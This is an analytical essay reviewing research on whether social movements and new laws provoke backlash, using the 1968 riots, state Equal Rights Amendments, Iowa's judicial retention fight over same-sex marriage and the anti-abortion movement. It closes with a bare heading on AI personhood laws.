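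Wasow has a good answer to the point that rain could have affected votes through farmers' harvests. If it had, rain at other times in April should have mattered too. But rain in the first days of April, before the assassination, had no detectable relationship with the November vote, and neither did rain between 11 and 30 April, when only about 5% of the month's violent protests took place. This doesn't rule out effects of rain specific to the week after King's death, such as its effect on memorials.

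Another problem is that a single storm covers hundreds of counties. Gelman (2017) made this point about a study that used rain to measure the effects of rallies by the Tea Party, a conservative movement. The study had 2,758 counties, but Gelman thought it was "more of an N=5 or N=10 thing". If one storm covered a region that was moving towards the Democrats for other reasons, rain would seem to help them. *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) shows with simulations that standard tests find an effect of rain in up to 99% of cases where none exists.

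Wasow's two checks help less with this problem, because each covers only a few storms. A more convincing test would repeat the calculation with rainfall from several hundred weeks without riots and see how often an effect of 6 or 7 points turns up by chance. Without such a test, the direction of Wasow's result, which the county comparisons also support, is more reliable than its size.

Wasow also simulated the 1968 election without the April riots, and the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of the simulations. He assumed a loss of only 1.96 points in exposed counties, so the result does not depend on the large rainfall estimate. Ryan Enos, a political scientist quoted by Stanford Social Innovation Review, warns against applying this finding to recent protests because the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive and racial attitudes have changed.

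### Changed minds or changed behaviour?

Of these studies, only Tankard and Paluck's comes close to separating created from revealed opposition. They asked people for their own opinions, which approximate private opposition, and for their views of what other Americans think, which are one of the main reasons people voice or hide opposition. They found no sign that the ruling created opposition on average, and perceived norms changed in a way that would tend to silence existing opponents. But because people reported their own opinions, someone who turned against same-sex marriage and was embarrassed about it could have hidden the change.

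A change in people's willingness to admit opposition could also hide backlash in the null results of Bishin and colleagues. If 400 people in a town oppose same-sex marriage and half would admit it, a survey would count 200 opponents. If a ruling raised opposition to 500 but only 40% would admit it, the survey would still count 200, even though the ruling had turned 100 people against same-sex marriage. Such a large fall in candour is unlikely in an anonymous online questionnaire, so the results are reasonable evidence that private opinion did not move much either. But Bishin and colleagues measured only the total effect on what people reported.

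Turnbull-Dugarte's result also combines any change in opinion with any change in willingness to express it. Some of the Israelis who seemed less tolerant after *Obergefell* may have changed their minds, while others may have held the same view in May and felt less need to hide it from an interviewer in July. A list experiment could have helped distinguish the two groups, but the sample of 647 people was too small for one.

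Wasow studied votes, which are secret, so embarrassment matters less. But a party's share of the vote can fall without anyone changing their mind. Riots might have led white voters who had long disliked the civil rights movement to leave the Democrats, as many white southerners already had. They might also have brought out people who usually stayed at home. If a county's 1,000 voters are evenly divided and another 40 Republicans turn out, the Democratic share falls from 50% to 48.1%, about the loss Wasow assumed in the simulation of the 1968 election.

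## Did the campaigns for state Equal Rights Amendments cause a backlash, or did the laws?

Opponents of a successful campaign may be reacting to the campaigning or to the law it won. To find out which, a researcher needs places where campaigners lost as well as places where they won. In the 1970s, voters in some American states added an Equal Rights Amendment, a clause declaring men and women equal under the law, to the state constitution, while voters in other states rejected one. Wheaton (2022), in *Laws, Beliefs, and Backlash*, uses these votes to estimate the effects of the campaigns and the amendments separately. He concludes that the campaigns had no significant effect on men's belief in equality, and that the amendments sharply reduced it. This is a working paper, and nobody appears to have published a replication.

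### The amendments and the surveys

Congress approved the better-known national Equal Rights Amendment in March 1972, and American Heritage reports that 30 of the necessary 38 states ratified it within a year. Then ratification almost stopped. Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative activist, led opponents who argued that the amendment would cost women legal protections and make them liable to military service. The amendment failed in 1982, three states short of the number it needed.

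A state could amend its own constitution regardless of what happened nationally. Wheaton's estimates are based on 16 amendments, from Illinois in 1970 to Rhode Island in 1986. Both parties had endorsed equal rights in their national platforms, so the adopting states don't divide neatly by party. The legal consequences were uncertain, and supporters often valued the amendments as symbols, but the amendments had some practical effect. Ms. Magazine's *The State of State Equal Rights Amendments* (2022) describes a Colorado case in which the court relied on the amendment to reject the old presumption that a husband owned all the household goods.

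Wheaton measures opinion with the American National Election Studies, the same surveys that Flores and Barclay used. Since 1972, interviewers have asked people to place themselves on a seven-point scale, where 1 means that men and women should have an equal role in running business, industry and government, and 7 means that a woman's place is in the home. Wheaton counts answers of 1, 2 or 3 as favourable to equality. He applies difference-in-differences across all the states and survey years. As a check, he also compares only counties on either side of a border between a state with an amendment and one without.

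| Who answered | Change in share favourable to equality | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −5.8 points | 5 points |
| Men | −15.0 points | 9 points |
| Women | +1.5 points | 4 points |
| Men in border counties | −17.5 points | 8 points |
| Women in border counties | −4.1 points | 7 points |

Most of the change among men was at the ends of the scale. The share choosing 1 fell by 14 points and the share choosing 7 rose by 8, while the shares choosing the positions in between changed little. Some men may have jumped from one extreme to the other, or men all along the scale may have moved a step or two, with arrivals at each middle position offsetting departures. Wheaton's data don't follow individuals, so they can't show which happened.

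All these changes are relative to other states. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Do Social Laws Always Cause a Backlash?*, men's belief in equality kept rising in the amendment states, but at a much lower level. Wheaton told the magazine that the amendments set that belief back "by about a decade or so".

Republicans also gained votes. In the surveys, the share of people reporting a Republican vote rose by about 5 points, or 6 in border counties. In official returns, the Republican lead over the Democrats grew by about 5 points, or 10 in border counties, though a 10-point change in the lead requires only 5% of voters to switch parties. The reported Democratic vote did not fall, so some of the new Republican voters may otherwise have not voted or voted for a third party.

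Men's support for equality dropped soon after an amendment and stayed lower, but the Republican gain came mostly in the 1980s, when Ronald Reagan was the party's candidate, and later faded. In 1980 the Republican Party removed support for the national amendment from its platform, according to a timeline from the public broadcaster WGBH. Some men may have objected to the amendments for years before a party gave them a way to vote on that objection, as white southerners did in Kuziemko and Washington's study.

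Wheaton also considers whether men had only changed how they used the scale. A man who was lukewarm about the amendment might have called himself a 2 before it passed and a 4 afterwards, because the amendment had become the new standard of support. In that case, men should also have started placing the parties differently, but their placement of the Democrats did not change. Married people, but not single people, also reported being less happy after their state adopted an amendment, which a change in the meaning of a survey question would not explain.

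### How firm is the drop among men?

Wheaton reports that men's attitudes in the amendment states were not already diverging before the amendments passed, but the dates of the surveys and amendments limit how much this check can show. Illinois, Pennsylvania and Virginia adopted their amendments before the 1972 survey, so they have no survey from before adoption. Eight more states adopted theirs in 1972 or 1973 and have at most one. Seeing a trend requires at least two, which only the other five states could have.

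The one earlier survey may also have come too late to measure opinion before the campaign. Ballotpedia's *Washington HJR 61, Equal Rights Regardless of Sex Amendment (1972)* shows that Washington State voted on the amendment on 7 November 1972, the day of the presidential election around which the survey took place. Residents therefore answered during the campaign or just after it, so the starting figure already included any opposition the campaign had created, and Wheaton's method would miss it.

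The samples are also small. Wheaton's main analysis includes 10,448 men interviewed between 1972 and 1998, or about 750 per survey and 15 per state in each survey. To test whether chance could explain the result, he reassigned the amendments to random states and years thousands of times. Fewer than one in 2,000 of these reassignments produced as large a drop. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the test doesn't show that, without the amendments, the adopting states would have followed the same path as the others.

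Before the amendments, women in the adopting states were more sympathetic to equality than women elsewhere, and their attitudes were already following a different trend. Wheaton takes this as a sign that these states were becoming more liberal, which would make the drop in men's support for equality more striking. But enthusiasm for women's rights may have been unusually high when the states voted and then returned to normal. Wheaton responds that a general swing to the right would have affected other opinions, and he found no significant change on eight other questions, including segregation, busing and trust in government. The change on abortion was not significant either, but the estimate was a 7-point fall in approval, with a margin of error of about 9 points.

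States adopted amendments in different years, which creates another difficulty because the standard calculation compares later adopters partly with states that already have an amendment. Suppose an amendment lowers support by 5 points in its first two years and by another 8 in the next two. State A adopts one in 1974 and State B in 1976. Between 1976 and 1978, support falls by 5 points in State B and by 8 in State A. Compared with State A, State B appears to have gained 3 points from its amendment, even though the amendment lowered support there by 5.

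Wheaton reran the main analysis with Chaisemartin and D'Haultfoeuille's method, which guards against this. The estimated drop among men grew from 15 points to 19, but the margin of error also grew, to about 18 points. There is still a drop, but its size could be anywhere from 2 points to 37. He reports no such check for the analysis that separates the effect of the campaigns from that of the laws.

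### Separating the campaign from the law

To separate the effects of the campaigns from those of the laws, Wheaton sorts the states into those that adopted an amendment, those that voted on one and rejected it, and those that never voted. The rejecting states had a campaign but no amendment, so comparing them with the states that never voted gives the effect of the campaign. The adopting states had both, so comparing them with the rejecting states gives the effect of the law.

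| Effect among men | Estimate | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign (rejected compared with never voted) | −2.5 points | −13 to +8 |
| Law (adopted compared with rejected) | −17.7 points | −28 to −7 |

Wheaton concludes that the effect came entirely from the laws. The estimated effect of the laws is well below zero, but the estimate for campaigns is too imprecise to show that they had no effect. The data are consistent with campaigns causing a 12-point drop, which would be most of the 15-point drop in the main analysis.

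The imprecision comes from the rejecting states, which Wheaton never lists or counts, but the number of men in them can be estimated. The campaign comparison includes 6,089 men and the law comparison 4,903, for a total of 10,992 that counts the men in the rejecting states twice. If the two comparisons cover all 10,448 men in the main analysis, the rejecting states have 544 men, or about 40 per survey over the 26 years. The number would be higher if the comparisons covered fewer years or left out some states, but it is unlikely to be large.

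At least three states rejected an amendment in the 1970s. Wisconsin's lost by 54% to 46%, according to Ballotpedia's *Wisconsin Question 2, Equal Rights Regardless of Sex Amendment (April 1973)*. New York and New Jersey rejected theirs on the same day in November 1975, and Laing (1975), in *Voter's in Jersey, New York, Defeat State-Wide ERA's*, reported a margin of 59% to 41% in New York with the count still under way. Wheaton's analysis may not count New Jersey as a rejecting state, because he lists it as having adopted an equality clause in 1947. If many of the men in the campaign estimate are from New York, the estimate also includes the effect of anything else that was changing opinion there, such as New York City's near-bankruptcy in 1975.

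An error in these few states would also push the two estimates in opposite directions. Suppose the real effects were −7.5 points for the campaign and −12.7 for the law, but the men interviewed in the rejecting states in the later surveys happened to be 5 points more favourable to equality than men there overall. The campaign would then look 5 points less harmful than it was and the law 5 points more harmful, which gives exactly Wheaton's figures. An error of that size would be unremarkable, since it is about one standard error. Even if campaigns and laws had equal effects, chance would produce a gap as large as Wheaton's roughly 4% to 14% of the time.

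The campaigns may also have differed between the adopting and rejecting states. Thirteen of the 16 adopting states had their amendments by the end of 1974, most while states were rushing to ratify the national one. New York and New Jersey rejected theirs after that rush had ended. UCLA Anderson Review describes the campaigns in the rejecting states as equally vigorous, but Wheaton doesn't measure how vigorous they were. Opponents were probably stronger where they won, and voters there may have heard more arguments against equality. Ballot wording may have mattered too, since Wisconsin's ballot told voters that a yes vote would require the state to revise many of its laws.

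States that never voted also saw campaigning. Schlafly's organisation, STOP ERA, worked in 26 states during the fight over the national amendment, according to WGBH, and surveys from the late 1970s and early 1980s found that 88% of Americans had heard of the amendment. So the campaign estimate measures only the added effect of a state referendum, on top of a national debate that almost everyone already knew about.

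Wheaton describes ballot measures as resulting from petitions, but legislatures put the amendment on the ballot in Wisconsin, Washington and, according to Ballotpedia's *New York Amendment 1, Equal Rights Regardless of Sex Amendment (1975)*, New York. In some states that never voted, legislators may have blocked a vote because they or their constituents disliked the idea. Opinion in those states could have been changing differently for reasons unrelated to any campaign.

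A law also prolongs the debate, so men may have been reacting to what opponents said after the vote. Wheaton counted local newspaper articles and found that coverage of the Equal Rights Amendment increased after a state adopted its own, without becoming more negative. But he classified an article as positive if it mentioned the amendment and contained the word "good", "necessary" or "positive", so a report of a good turnout at a Schlafly rally against the amendment would count as positive.

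A test based on television is more convincing. Some people live in one state but get most of their local news from another. When the state supplying the news had an amendment, men watching in other states became, if anything, more favourable to equality, by 5 or 6 points, although the estimate is only borderline significant. So news about an amendment doesn't seem to have been enough to cause a backlash.

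Wheaton's study gives moderately good evidence that men's stated support for equality fell behind after amendments passed, and weaker evidence that the campaigns were harmless. Even if the laws caused the backlash and the campaigns did not, advocates still contributed to it, because few of these amendments would have passed without them. But a movement would then face backlash only after winning, when it would at least have the law.

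### Saying more than one believes

Wheaton explains the backlash with a model in which nobody's ideals change. Each adult has an ideal position and chooses a position to express. People prefer to be sincere, but they also want their children and neighbours to share their ideals. Children's views are a mixture of what their parents express and what the law signals. When the law moves away from a parent's ideal, the parent exaggerates their position to compensate.

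In the simplest version, a parent with ideal b who lives under a law at position L expresses

x = [(1 + αγ)b − αγ(1 − γ)L] / (1 + αγ²)

Here γ is the parent's share of influence over the child, with the law supplying the rest, and α is how much the parent cares about the child's view compared with being sincere. The law has no effect on what the parent says if the parent doesn't care about the child's view (α = 0). It also has no effect if the parent has no influence (γ = 0), because exaggerating would be useless, or complete influence (γ = 1), because exaggerating would be unnecessary.

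Take a scale on which 0 is full equality and 100 is complete separation of men's and women's roles. Let α be 4 and γ be 0.5, so the formula becomes x = (3b − L) / 2. A father's ideal is 60, and so is the law. He says 60, and his son grows up believing 60. Now an amendment moves the law to 20:

| | Believes without the amendment | Says without the amendment | Believes with the amendment | Says with the amendment |
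|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father | 60 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Son | 60 | 60 | 50 | 65 |

The father is voicing more opposition than he feels in order to influence others. His ideal is still 60, and he had not been hiding anything, so his new opposition is neither created nor revealed. A parishioner who signs a petition because the whole pew has signed also overstates his opposition, but he does it to please others.

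A neighbour whose ideal is 20 exaggerated in the other direction under the old law and said 0. Now that the law matches his ideal, he no longer needs to exaggerate and says 20. He had reservations about full equality all along, so in his case the amendment revealed them. Anyone listening to the two men would hear both move 20 points against equality.

The son voices more opposition to equality than he would have without the amendment (65 rather than 60), but privately he opposes it less (50 rather than 60). In this version of the model, the law always moves the next generation's beliefs towards its own position, however hard parents push back. If the model is right, the amendments increased voiced opposition while reducing private opposition, as the campaign did in Town D.

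Some of Wheaton's evidence fits the idea that parents were countering the law's influence on their children. Liberal and conservative men moved against equality by similar amounts, which would be unlikely if they were reacting out of anger at the government. Men with school-age children moved by about 12 points, compared with about 8 for other men. Men born in the decade after an amendment were less favourable to equality than the dates alone would predict. Among men born in the following decade, this was true only in politically uniform counties, where neighbours reinforce what parents say. In a survey Wheaton commissioned, 40% of respondents thought a state social law would influence their children's beliefs, while 12% thought it would not.

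The father in the model exaggerates for his son's benefit, but the election survey recorded what men told an interviewer. A man has little reason to exaggerate to a stranger, or in a polling booth, unless he has got into the habit. The simpler explanations are that some men changed their minds or felt freer to voice an old objection. Men without school-age children also moved by 8 points, so concern for children can't fully explain the shift, although the model also covers people who want to influence their neighbours.

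Some of the objections were probably latent. *Are Women People?*, an article in the online history magazine Origins, notes that Americans tend to support an Equal Rights Amendment described as equal pay for equal work. Their support weakens when they see it as an attack on differences between the sexes in private life, such as who cooks dinner. A man could have sincerely placed himself near the equality end of the scale in 1972 and discovered his objection only when his state wrote equality into its constitution. If he would have reacted the same way to any explanation of the amendment, then the amendment revealed his opposition. A private measure of opinion from the 1970s might have distinguished latent opposition from a change of mind, but Wheaton had only the public answers.

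The model also doesn't explain why only men reacted. Wheaton suggests that traditional roles matter more to men's identity than to women's. Yet a woman led the organised opposition while women's survey answers barely changed, so the survey alone would have been a poor guide to who was organising against the amendment.

### Do all major social laws provoke a backlash?

Wheaton argues that the state amendments are typical, and that virtually every major American social law of the past half-century has provoked a backlash. He includes the civil rights laws of the 1960s and the legalisation of abortion, interracial marriage, same-sex marriage and medical marijuana. He finds the same for conservative laws, such as bans on same-sex marriage and looser rules on carrying guns. He finds no backlash against changes in income tax or the minimum wage, and suggests that people care less about passing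 on their views on tax rates.

The evidence on some of these laws is thin. For interracial marriage, Wheaton has one survey from 1958 and another from 1968, the year after the Supreme Court struck down the remaining bans. Between the two surveys, Congress passed the main civil rights laws, which had their greatest effect in many of the same southern states, so any hostility to those laws would look like a reaction to the marriage ruling. The abortion estimate compares 1972 with 1976, so earlier trends can't be checked there either.

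The civil rights results are mixed. Wheaton uses the Gallup question about voting for a Black president, and his estimate of the Voting Rights Act's effect depends on the share of residents who were Black. His figures imply that, relative to places the Act did not cover, white support for such a candidate fell by about 14 points where 40% of residents were Black and rose by about 16 points where 10% were. The estimated effect is zero at about 26%. This is evidence of a backlash in parts of the South and of roughly the opposite in the rest of the area the Act covered.

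Wheaton's conclusion about same-sex marriage is the hardest of his to reconcile with other research. He estimates that legalisation lowered people's warmth towards gay people by 4.7 points on the 100-point thermometer. Bishin and colleagues found no such drop, but their experiment could have missed one of this size. Hehman and colleagues found that bias rose in the last 15 states to legalise, which is consistent with Wheaton's estimate.

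But Wheaton's data run from 2012 to 2016, and by 2016 same-sex marriage was legal in every state, so the estimate must rely heavily on comparisons with states that had legalised it earlier. Suppose warmth rose by 10 points in those states and by 5 in the states that legalised it later. The calculation would show a 5-point backlash in the later states, even though people there had also become warmer.

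Other studies of the same kind of law found the opposite. *Effect of State and Local Sexual Orientation Anti-Discrimination Laws on Labor Market* (2024) uses Pew polls to compare states that banned discrimination against gay workers with states that did not. Support for same-sex marriage had moved in parallel in the two groups before the laws, and afterwards it rose significantly and persistently in the states that passed them. *No Backlash to Value-Aligned Policies* uses surveys that were already under way when major recent American immigration reforms happened, and finds no backlash.

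If Wheaton's model also applies to conservative changes, the Supreme Court's 2022 *Dobbs* ruling, which ended the constitutional right to abortion, should have made Americans more supportive of abortion. For a doctoral thesis, Fornaro told some survey respondents about the ruling and found that this changed neither their own attitudes nor their impression of public opinion. But most of them had probably already heard about *Dobbs*, so the experiment could have missed a reaction that came before the survey.

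## Where does organised opposition come from when public opinion has not moved?

A movement can lose elections, face hostile bills and see its opponents raise money while public opinion moves in its favour. In November 2010, in a vote that newspapers called a backlash, Iowans removed three of the state Supreme Court justices who had legalised same-sex marriage the year before, although repeated interviews and later polls showed support for same-sex marriage rising. Elections depend on who turns out and what they have heard as well as on opinion, and an organised campaign can change the first two without changing anyone's view of marriage.

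### Opposition that starts with leaders

Bishin and colleagues explain such defeats with a theory of elite-led mobilisation, in which elites are people with power or influence who already oppose gay rights. Heads of national organisations and wealthy donors provide money and strategy, state affiliates and lobbyists draft bills, and pastors and church activists talk to voters. These elites want to block particular laws, but also to gain members, donations and access to politicians. When a city considers a gay-rights ordinance, they can tell supporters that their values are under attack and ask for help.

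In January 1996, conservative organisations formed the National Campaign to Protect Marriage, which wrote state bills against same-sex marriage and lobbied for them. By the end of the year, 41 states had considered such a bill. Legislators may have expected the bills to be popular, but public anger is unlikely to have arisen independently in 41 states within a year.

### Six donors and three judges

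In Iowa's retention elections, voters decide only whether a judge stays in office. No justice had lost one in 48 years. After the marriage ruling in April 2009, opponents first pressed for a constitutional amendment. Sixteen months after the ruling, Bob Vander Plaats, who had just lost the Republican primary for governor, launched the campaign against the justices.

Opponents spent almost $1 million. They ran hundreds of television advertisements and organised more than 100 pastors to speak against the justices on three Sundays before the vote. The justices refused to raise money or campaign, and their supporters began advertising less than three weeks before the election. Each justice received between 45% and 46% of the vote.

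Bishin and colleagues reasoned that if the ruling had angered the public, many Iowans would have given small sums to the campaign. If national leaders were behind it, a few donors would have given large sums from outside the state. They compared the money with donations to two other challengers in Iowa that year, a Democrat who lost a Senate race by nearly 31 points and a Republican who won the governorship:

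| Campaign in Iowa, 2010 | Donors | Average donation | Share of money from Iowa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the three justices | 6 | about $165,000 | 1% |
| Senate challenger | 1,623 | $2,251 | 60% |
| Challenger for governor | 13,995 | $630 | 76% |

Iowans were clearly willing to give money to politics, even to a candidate with little chance, but they gave almost nothing to this campaign.

The comparison with other states is less clear. Bishin and colleagues collected figures on every judge who faced funded opposition in a retention election between 2010 and 2014. On average, 18% of the opposition money in Iowa came from inside the state, compared with almost 62% elsewhere. The Iowa average includes a 2012 campaign against a fourth justice, who kept his seat even though 68% of the money against him came from Iowans.

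The averages also give each judge equal weight, though one campaign often targeted several. Three Colorado judges who together faced about $39,000 of opposition therefore count three times as much as one Illinois judge who faced $3 million. Weighted by dollars, the in-state share outside Iowa was about 45%. Iowa in 2010 still stands out, but so does Alaska, where 96% of the money opposing a judge in a dispute over abortion came from outside the state.

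Donations don't measure how many people a campaign persuaded, because six donors can buy advertisements that change thousands of minds. A group that already has $1 million also has little reason to ask anyone for $20, so the lack of small donations is weak evidence that few Iowans were angry.

### The back of the ballot

The retention questions were on the back of the ballot, and many voters usually skip them. In 2002, 1,025,802 Iowans voted for governor, but only 620,642 voted on whether to retain Michael Streit, one of the three justices, so about 40% skipped the question. In 2010, about 13% skipped it. Advertisements and automated calls aimed at religious conservatives had told them to turn the ballot over.

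A judge could have lost his seat almost entirely because more people voted on whether to keep him. Suppose that, of 1,000 voters, 600 answer that question in 2002, and 420 of them (70%) vote to keep him. In 2010, 870 answer it. If the original 600 vote as before and all 270 newcomers vote to remove him, he gets 420 of 870 votes, or 48%, and loses.

This is an extreme case, because some of the newcomers surely supported the justices. Some people who voted to keep Streit in 2002 therefore probably voted to remove him in 2010, but they need not have changed their minds about marriage. Someone who had always opposed same-sex marriage had no reason to vote against Streit over the issue in 2002, seven years before the ruling.

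Bishin and colleagues compared Iowa's 99 counties to find out which voters had started answering the ballot question. For every 10 extra percentage points of evangelical church members in a county, the share of voters skipping the question fell by a further 6 to 7 points between 2002 and 2010. Voters in heavily evangelical counties skipped it more often than others in 2002 and slightly less often in 2010. The pattern held after accounting for support for Barack Obama in 2008. The researchers treated growth in turnout as a sign of mass anger, but the counties where turnout grew most did not show a larger fall in skipping.

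They conclude that skipping fell only in evangelical counties, but their estimates imply a much wider change. In a county with no evangelicals and unchanged turnout, skipping would have fallen by 17 or 18 points, compared with about 26 points across the state. So the campaign, or the publicity around it, seems to have reached voters everywhere and had the most effect where evangelicals were numerous. County figures also can't show whether the new participants in those counties were evangelicals or their neighbours.

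Turnout is also a poor test of mass anger. If the ruling had turned one voter in ten against the justices in every county, neither turnout nor evangelical membership would have shown it. The repeated interviews are better evidence that opinion had not turned against gay marriage. They also suggest why evangelicals were easy to mobilise. About 55% of them called gay marriage the most important or a very important issue, compared with 25% of other Iowans, though both groups had heard the same amount about the ruling.

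Party loyalty also mattered. The justices lost less support in counties that had voted for Obama, and this pattern was stronger than the one for evangelicals. Some of the vote may therefore have reflected general conservative discontent in a good year for Iowa Republicans. But all 14 judges who faced funded opposition in other states between 2010 and 2014 kept their seats, so discontent alone probably wouldn't have been enough to unseat the justices.

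### Losing on one issue and reopening the fight on another

Opponents who lose on one issue may take up another to regain control of the political agenda, a process that Vesla Weaver's *Frontlash* (2007) calls frontlash. Her main case is American crime policy. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 made open defence of segregation disreputable, but many politicians who had fought the Act stayed in office and began to campaign on crime. When riots broke out later in the decade, these politicians presented the riots as lawlessness rather than protest. Liberals who didn't want to seem soft on crime moved towards the same position. Between 1973 and the end of the century, imprisonment increased six-fold.

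Weaver accepts that crime rose. She argues that the rise cannot fully explain the policy, because crime had been rising for almost a decade before politicians made it a national issue, and because courts began giving longer sentences for the same offences. But cities with more violence and little money for social programmes might have turned to police and prisons anyway, so it is hard to estimate how much of the change in policy came from the defeat over civil rights.

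Weaver uses "frontlash" only for cases in which people who have recently been defeated promote a new issue. A researcher who tracked only opposition to civil rights laws would miss frontlash, while one who counted any later hostile policy could find it after almost every reform. Weaver's cases include the business leaders and conservative legislators who could not stop the growth of unions in the 1930s and instead linked unions to communism. She excludes the dispute over affirmative action because opponents fought that policy directly, by appealing to colour-blind equality.

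The American religious right took up abortion in a partly similar way. In the late 1970s, the tax authorities moved to end tax exemptions for private Christian schools that did not meet rules on racial integration. Paul Weyrich, a conservative strategist, later said that this was what brought evangelicals into politics, and that he had failed to interest them in abortion. Greenhouse and Siegel report that in 1979 he nevertheless proposed putting abortion at the center of the movement's strategy, because it could divide the Democrats.

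### Abortion before and after 1973

Some opponents of abortion had organised years before *Roe v. Wade*. *Social Movement Lessons From the US Anti-Abortion Movement* (Harris, 2019) traces some of the first groups to 1966, and *Rallying the Right-to-Lifers* (Vander Broek, 2018) also finds the movement's origins in state and local organising during the decade before the ruling. In April 1967, America's Catholic bishops worried that campaigns to liberalise abortion laws had spread from 12 states to 31 in seven months. They voted $50,000 for a national effort against them, which began funding the National Right to Life Committee. By mid-1972, the committee had about 250 affiliated state and local groups.

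Abortion reform stalled in US state legislatures in the same years that it was becoming more popular. According to Greenhouse and Siegel, 64% of Americans, including 56% of Catholics, told Gallup in 1972 that abortion should be a decision for a woman and her doctor. A well-organised minority can stall a popular reform in this way.

But *Roe* also brought in many new activists. The sociologist Kristin Luker interviewed more than two hundred people from both sides of the conflict and found that many of the opponents had joined just after the ruling. The historian Daniel K. Williams reports that the main anti-abortion group in Michigan grew from 10,000 members to more than 50,000 in the six months to May 1973, and had 200,000 three years later.

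Both accounts can be true because a network of opponents can exist before a mass movement does. Before 1973, the national committee had almost no money and did not direct its local groups. The ruling then overrode abortion bans across the country at once, including in states where opponents had recently won. People who had relied on those bans now had a reason to join the existing groups.

*Roe* therefore didn't start organised opposition, but it probably made it much larger. How much larger is uncertain. Michigan's surge also followed a referendum in November 1972, in which opponents defeated a proposal to liberalise the state's law, and that campaign may have drawn some of the recruits.

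The date someone joined also doesn't show what they thought beforehand. A woman who signed up in February 1973 may have always objected to abortion, or she may have formed her view at a meeting she went to with a friend. The sociologist Ziad Munson collected the life histories of 82 anti-abortion activists. Christianity Today's *The Accidental Activists* (2010), a review of his book, reports that only 13% had contacted an organisation on their own initiative because of strong convictions, and that about half had been ambivalent about abortion or in favour of abortion rights before they took part. Lehigh University's *From a social outing to pro-life mobilization* describes his conclusion that action often comes before belief.

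Activists may misremember their earlier views, perhaps making their conversions seem more dramatic than they were. If Munson is right, though, organisations create some opponents as well as gathering existing ones. A ruling that draws people to their meetings can then create opposition indirectly, with little change in survey results. If 1% of the population become activists and half of them are converts, national opinion moves by half a percentage point.

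Larger groups of voters may also have followed their leaders. Greenhouse and Siegel cite research by Greg Adams, who found that Republicans in Congress began in 1979 to vote against abortion more often than Democrats did. Republican voters remained more favourable to abortion rights than Democratic voters until the late 1980s. That delay fits the idea that leaders moved first, but some voters may have changed parties rather than their views. Religion Online's *Abortion and Theology*, a review of Luker's book, describes what she called the "Paradox of Success", in which the anti-abortion movement had made large political gains since 1973 while the public as a whole grew more sympathetic to abortion.

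### Why didn't politicians use the opposition sooner?

If latent opponents are there all along, a politician could win their support by attacking a cause before it gains anything. Yet politicians often wait until a disadvantaged group has made some progress, and Foster (2021) argues in *Credibility and backlash* that they do so because earlier attacks would not have been believable.

In his model, a politician privately sides with one of two opposed groups. Suppose one group wants more immigration and the other, which is stronger, wants less. The politician makes a speech, each group decides how much support to give, and the politician uses that support to change policy. Politicians can say anything without penalty, so if the anti-immigration group is much stronger, every politician claims to be on its side. Its members can't tell which politicians mean it, so they hold back support.

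A politician who secretly favours immigration cannot make full use of support won by posing as an opponent, because activists who want less immigration will not campaign for more. Foster uses φ for the share of support that the politician cannot redirect. If φ is one-third and the anti-immigration group can give 100 units, the politician can redirect 67 of them. Lying therefore gives the politician more usable support than honesty if the pro-immigration group can offer only 50 units, but not if it can offer 70. In the second case, only genuine opponents of immigration gain by attacking immigrants, so the anti-immigration group can believe the attacks and give its full support.

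Writing ψA and ψB for the strengths of the weaker and stronger groups, speeches are believable when

1 − φ ≤ ψA / ψB ≤ 1 / (1 − φ)

If the two types of politician are equally common, Foster's formulas give these results for an anti-immigration group with a strength of 100:

| Strength of pro-immigration group | Are speeches believable? | Average policy shift against immigration |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | No | 1.4 |
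| 65 | No | 1.0 |
| 70 | Yes | 15.0 |
| 90 | Yes | 5.0 |
| 98 | Yes | 1.0 |

When the weaker group grows from 65 to 70, it becomes much worse off, and it recovers its earlier position only when it is almost as strong as its opponent. In an extension of the model, the weaker group will often refuse extra strength even when it is free. Nobody in the model changes their mind about immigration. The stronger group opposed it from the start and was waiting for a politician it could trust, so the change reveals opposition rather than creating it.

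Foster illustrates this with American immigration politics. For years, Republican politicians promised stricter enforcement while expressing sympathy for immigrants, and hardliners distrusted them. In 2006, millions of people marched against a bill that would have made it a felony to be in the country without legal status. The marches helped defeat the bill, but the marchers' opponents used them to raise money, and some organisers later doubted that the marches had been wise. By 2016, immigrants and their allies had enough political influence that Donald Trump's attacks on them seemed to lose him support, which helped convince hardliners that he was sincere.

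One case chosen to illustrate a model can't test it. Foster also acknowledges that earlier candidates such as Pat Buchanan were unquestionably opposed to immigration, and suggests that they lacked the social media, fundraising platforms and partisan news outlets that later helped Trump. If so, changes in the media may explain much of the timing. Some delays have other explanations. Iowa's religious conservatives, for example, had no marriage ruling to punish their justices for until 2009.

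### What would the organisation have done otherwise?

Bishin and colleagues conclude that gay rights groups should not delay, because their opponents appear to be people who already opposed them rather than new recruits. This is a good answer to the fear that the public will turn against a minority that asks for equality, but a weaker one to the fear of what opponents can do once they organise, even if they are few. If advocacy prompts them to hire staff, write bills and remove judges, it has caused harm without changing anyone's mind.

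The harm may also continue after the original event. *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* argues that each side's tactics keep the other side mobilised. Bishin and colleagues note that organised opponents can sometimes help a cause by pushing its supporters to agree on an agenda. That benefit probably would not have made up for the harm to the judges who lost their seats.

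To estimate the harm, a researcher has to ask what the organisation's staff, money and members would have been doing at that time without the advocacy. Suppose an organisation spends $1 million fighting a cause in the year after a campaign. If it would not otherwise have existed, the campaign caused all of that spending. If it would have spent $400,000 on the same fight anyway, the campaign added $600,000. If it would have spent that $600,000 opposing some other group's rights, the campaign diverted the money from that group to its own cause's opposition.

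Iowa's same-sex marriage ruling caused the 2010 campaign against three of the state's justices, but it probably added much less to the total resources of the national movement. The Family Research Council, a national Christian conservative group that worked to defeat the justices, had already taken part in the 1996 campaign for state marriage laws. Without the ruling, it would still have existed and would probably have fought same-sex marriage in other states, but it would have had little reason to oppose three Iowa judges. In Michigan, by contrast, a group that grew to twenty times its size within four years almost certainly gained members it would not have had without *Roe*.

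An organisation's founding date, past budgets and minutes can help to show whether it planned its opposition before the campaign began. So can evidence that it promotes restrictions where nobody has campaigned, for example by sending model bills against AI personhood to legislators in every state. Fundraising letters are less reliable, because leaders have an incentive to blame activists for a fight they had already planned. A strategy document written before the campaign is much better evidence than a fundraising letter sent after it.

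## Did advocacy for AI systems cause the state laws against AI personhood?

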